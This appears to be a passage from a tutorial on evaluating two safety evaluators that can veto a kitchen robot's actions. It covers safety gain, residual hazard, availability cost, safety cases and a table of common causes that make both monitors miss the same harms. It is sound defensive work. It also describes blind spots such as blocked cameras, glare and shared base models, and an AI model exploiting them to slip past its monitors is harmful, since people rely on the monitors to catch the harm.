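In a partial example of such an experiment, Wang and colleagues added two outside camera views and measured how well three models recognised contact with a person. They used the F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms. The score rose from 61.5 to 72.6 for GPT-5.5 and from 50.0 to 68.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 53.7 to 47.7 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Extra camera views therefore don't guarantee a better evaluator. They didn't report whether the models' joint misses fell.

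### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The joint miss rate doesn't show how much harm the evaluators prevent or how much work they interrupt. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Let $S$ be a score for the safety of everything that follows a decision, and $M$ a score for progress on the task. Averaged over the test cases, the measures are

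$$\text{safety gain}=S_{\text{with monitor}}-S_{\text{without}},$$
$$\text{residual hazard}=S_{\text{perfect perception}}-S_{\text{with monitor}},$$
$$\text{availability cost}=M_{\text{without}}-M_{\text{with monitor}}.$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger without the monitor. These scores can also give a crushed finger more weight than a splash of water, whereas a joint miss rate counts them equally.

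Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a monitor on a simulated car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian. Scored on how well it detected the car's perception errors, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. It did much worse when scored on accidents and driving time. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but cut the car's driving time by 80%.

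A monitor can make a system less safe. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site. If the monitor rejected a good site and no other was available, the drone stopped its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was.

We can use these measures to estimate how much harm a second veto would prevent for our robot. Assume that 100 of 10,000 runs would cause harm that both evaluators should detect, and that a stop always prevents it. With the miss rates from the table, the safety evaluator alone prevents 95 harms. Adding the task evaluator prevents 2 more, leaving a residual hazard of 3 harms. If their errors were independent, it would prevent 4.5 more. If the second veto also interrupts another 4% of the harmless runs, it stops about 400 of them to prevent those 2 harms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harms are.

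### Common causes in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to write one for advanced AI. Developers define the system and the outcomes they must prevent, justify their assumptions about where it will operate, and divide it into parts. They then assess the parts separately and together. In the last step, they list what could make many AI systems misbehave at once and rule out each cause. This step is meant for AI systems that act together, but the same procedure suits evaluators that miss the same problems.

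The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), helps to fill in the list. It covers sensor faults, changes in lighting or weather, unfamiliar objects and familiar objects that look unusual, and recommends testing a monitor on every threat that the safety analysis identifies. For our two evaluators, part of the list might look like this:

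| Possible common cause | Test | Evidence of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked camera | Stage the same spills with and without the jug | Joint misses concentrate in the blocked scenes |
| Glare or a faulty image sensor | Add the fault to recordings of known harms | Joint misses rise as the fault gets worse |
| Hazard missing from the labelling instructions | Stage puddles and cracked glass, and measure the outcome | Both evaluators approve harm in plain view |
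| Shared base model | Retrain one evaluator from another model | Joint misses fall |
| Unfamiliar dishes | Repeat the trials with new shapes and materials | Joint misses rise with the new dishes |

The joint miss rate can then be used to estimate the remaining risk. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, multiplies the probability of a dangerous event by the probability that both protective barriers fail, including failures from a common cause. If one run in 1,000 is harmful and both evaluators miss the same 3% of harmful runs, about 30 runs in a million will cause harm that neither detects. If the evaluators were assumed to fail independently, the predicted joint miss rate of 0.5% would give an estimate of 5 runs in a million.

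A safety case also has to specify which versions of the evaluators it covers. The developer needs to repeat the test when either evaluator changes or when the policy changes, since training the policy can make joint misses more common. An outside supplier may change a model without notice. In Yang's study, a different version from the one requested answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches, and 36 of those substitutions were visible only in the log of each call. Retesting on stored recordings can be cheap. Lee, Moon and colleagues rescored 4,324 items with a new version of Jev for 14 US cents and found 29 confident misses, compared with 30 before.

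No list of causes is complete, so some of the staged harms should come from people who haven't seen the list, such as cooks or waiters. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking a safety case after approval and withdraw the approval if new evidence contradicts it. An injury at our table that both evaluators approved and that matched no listed cause would be such evidence.
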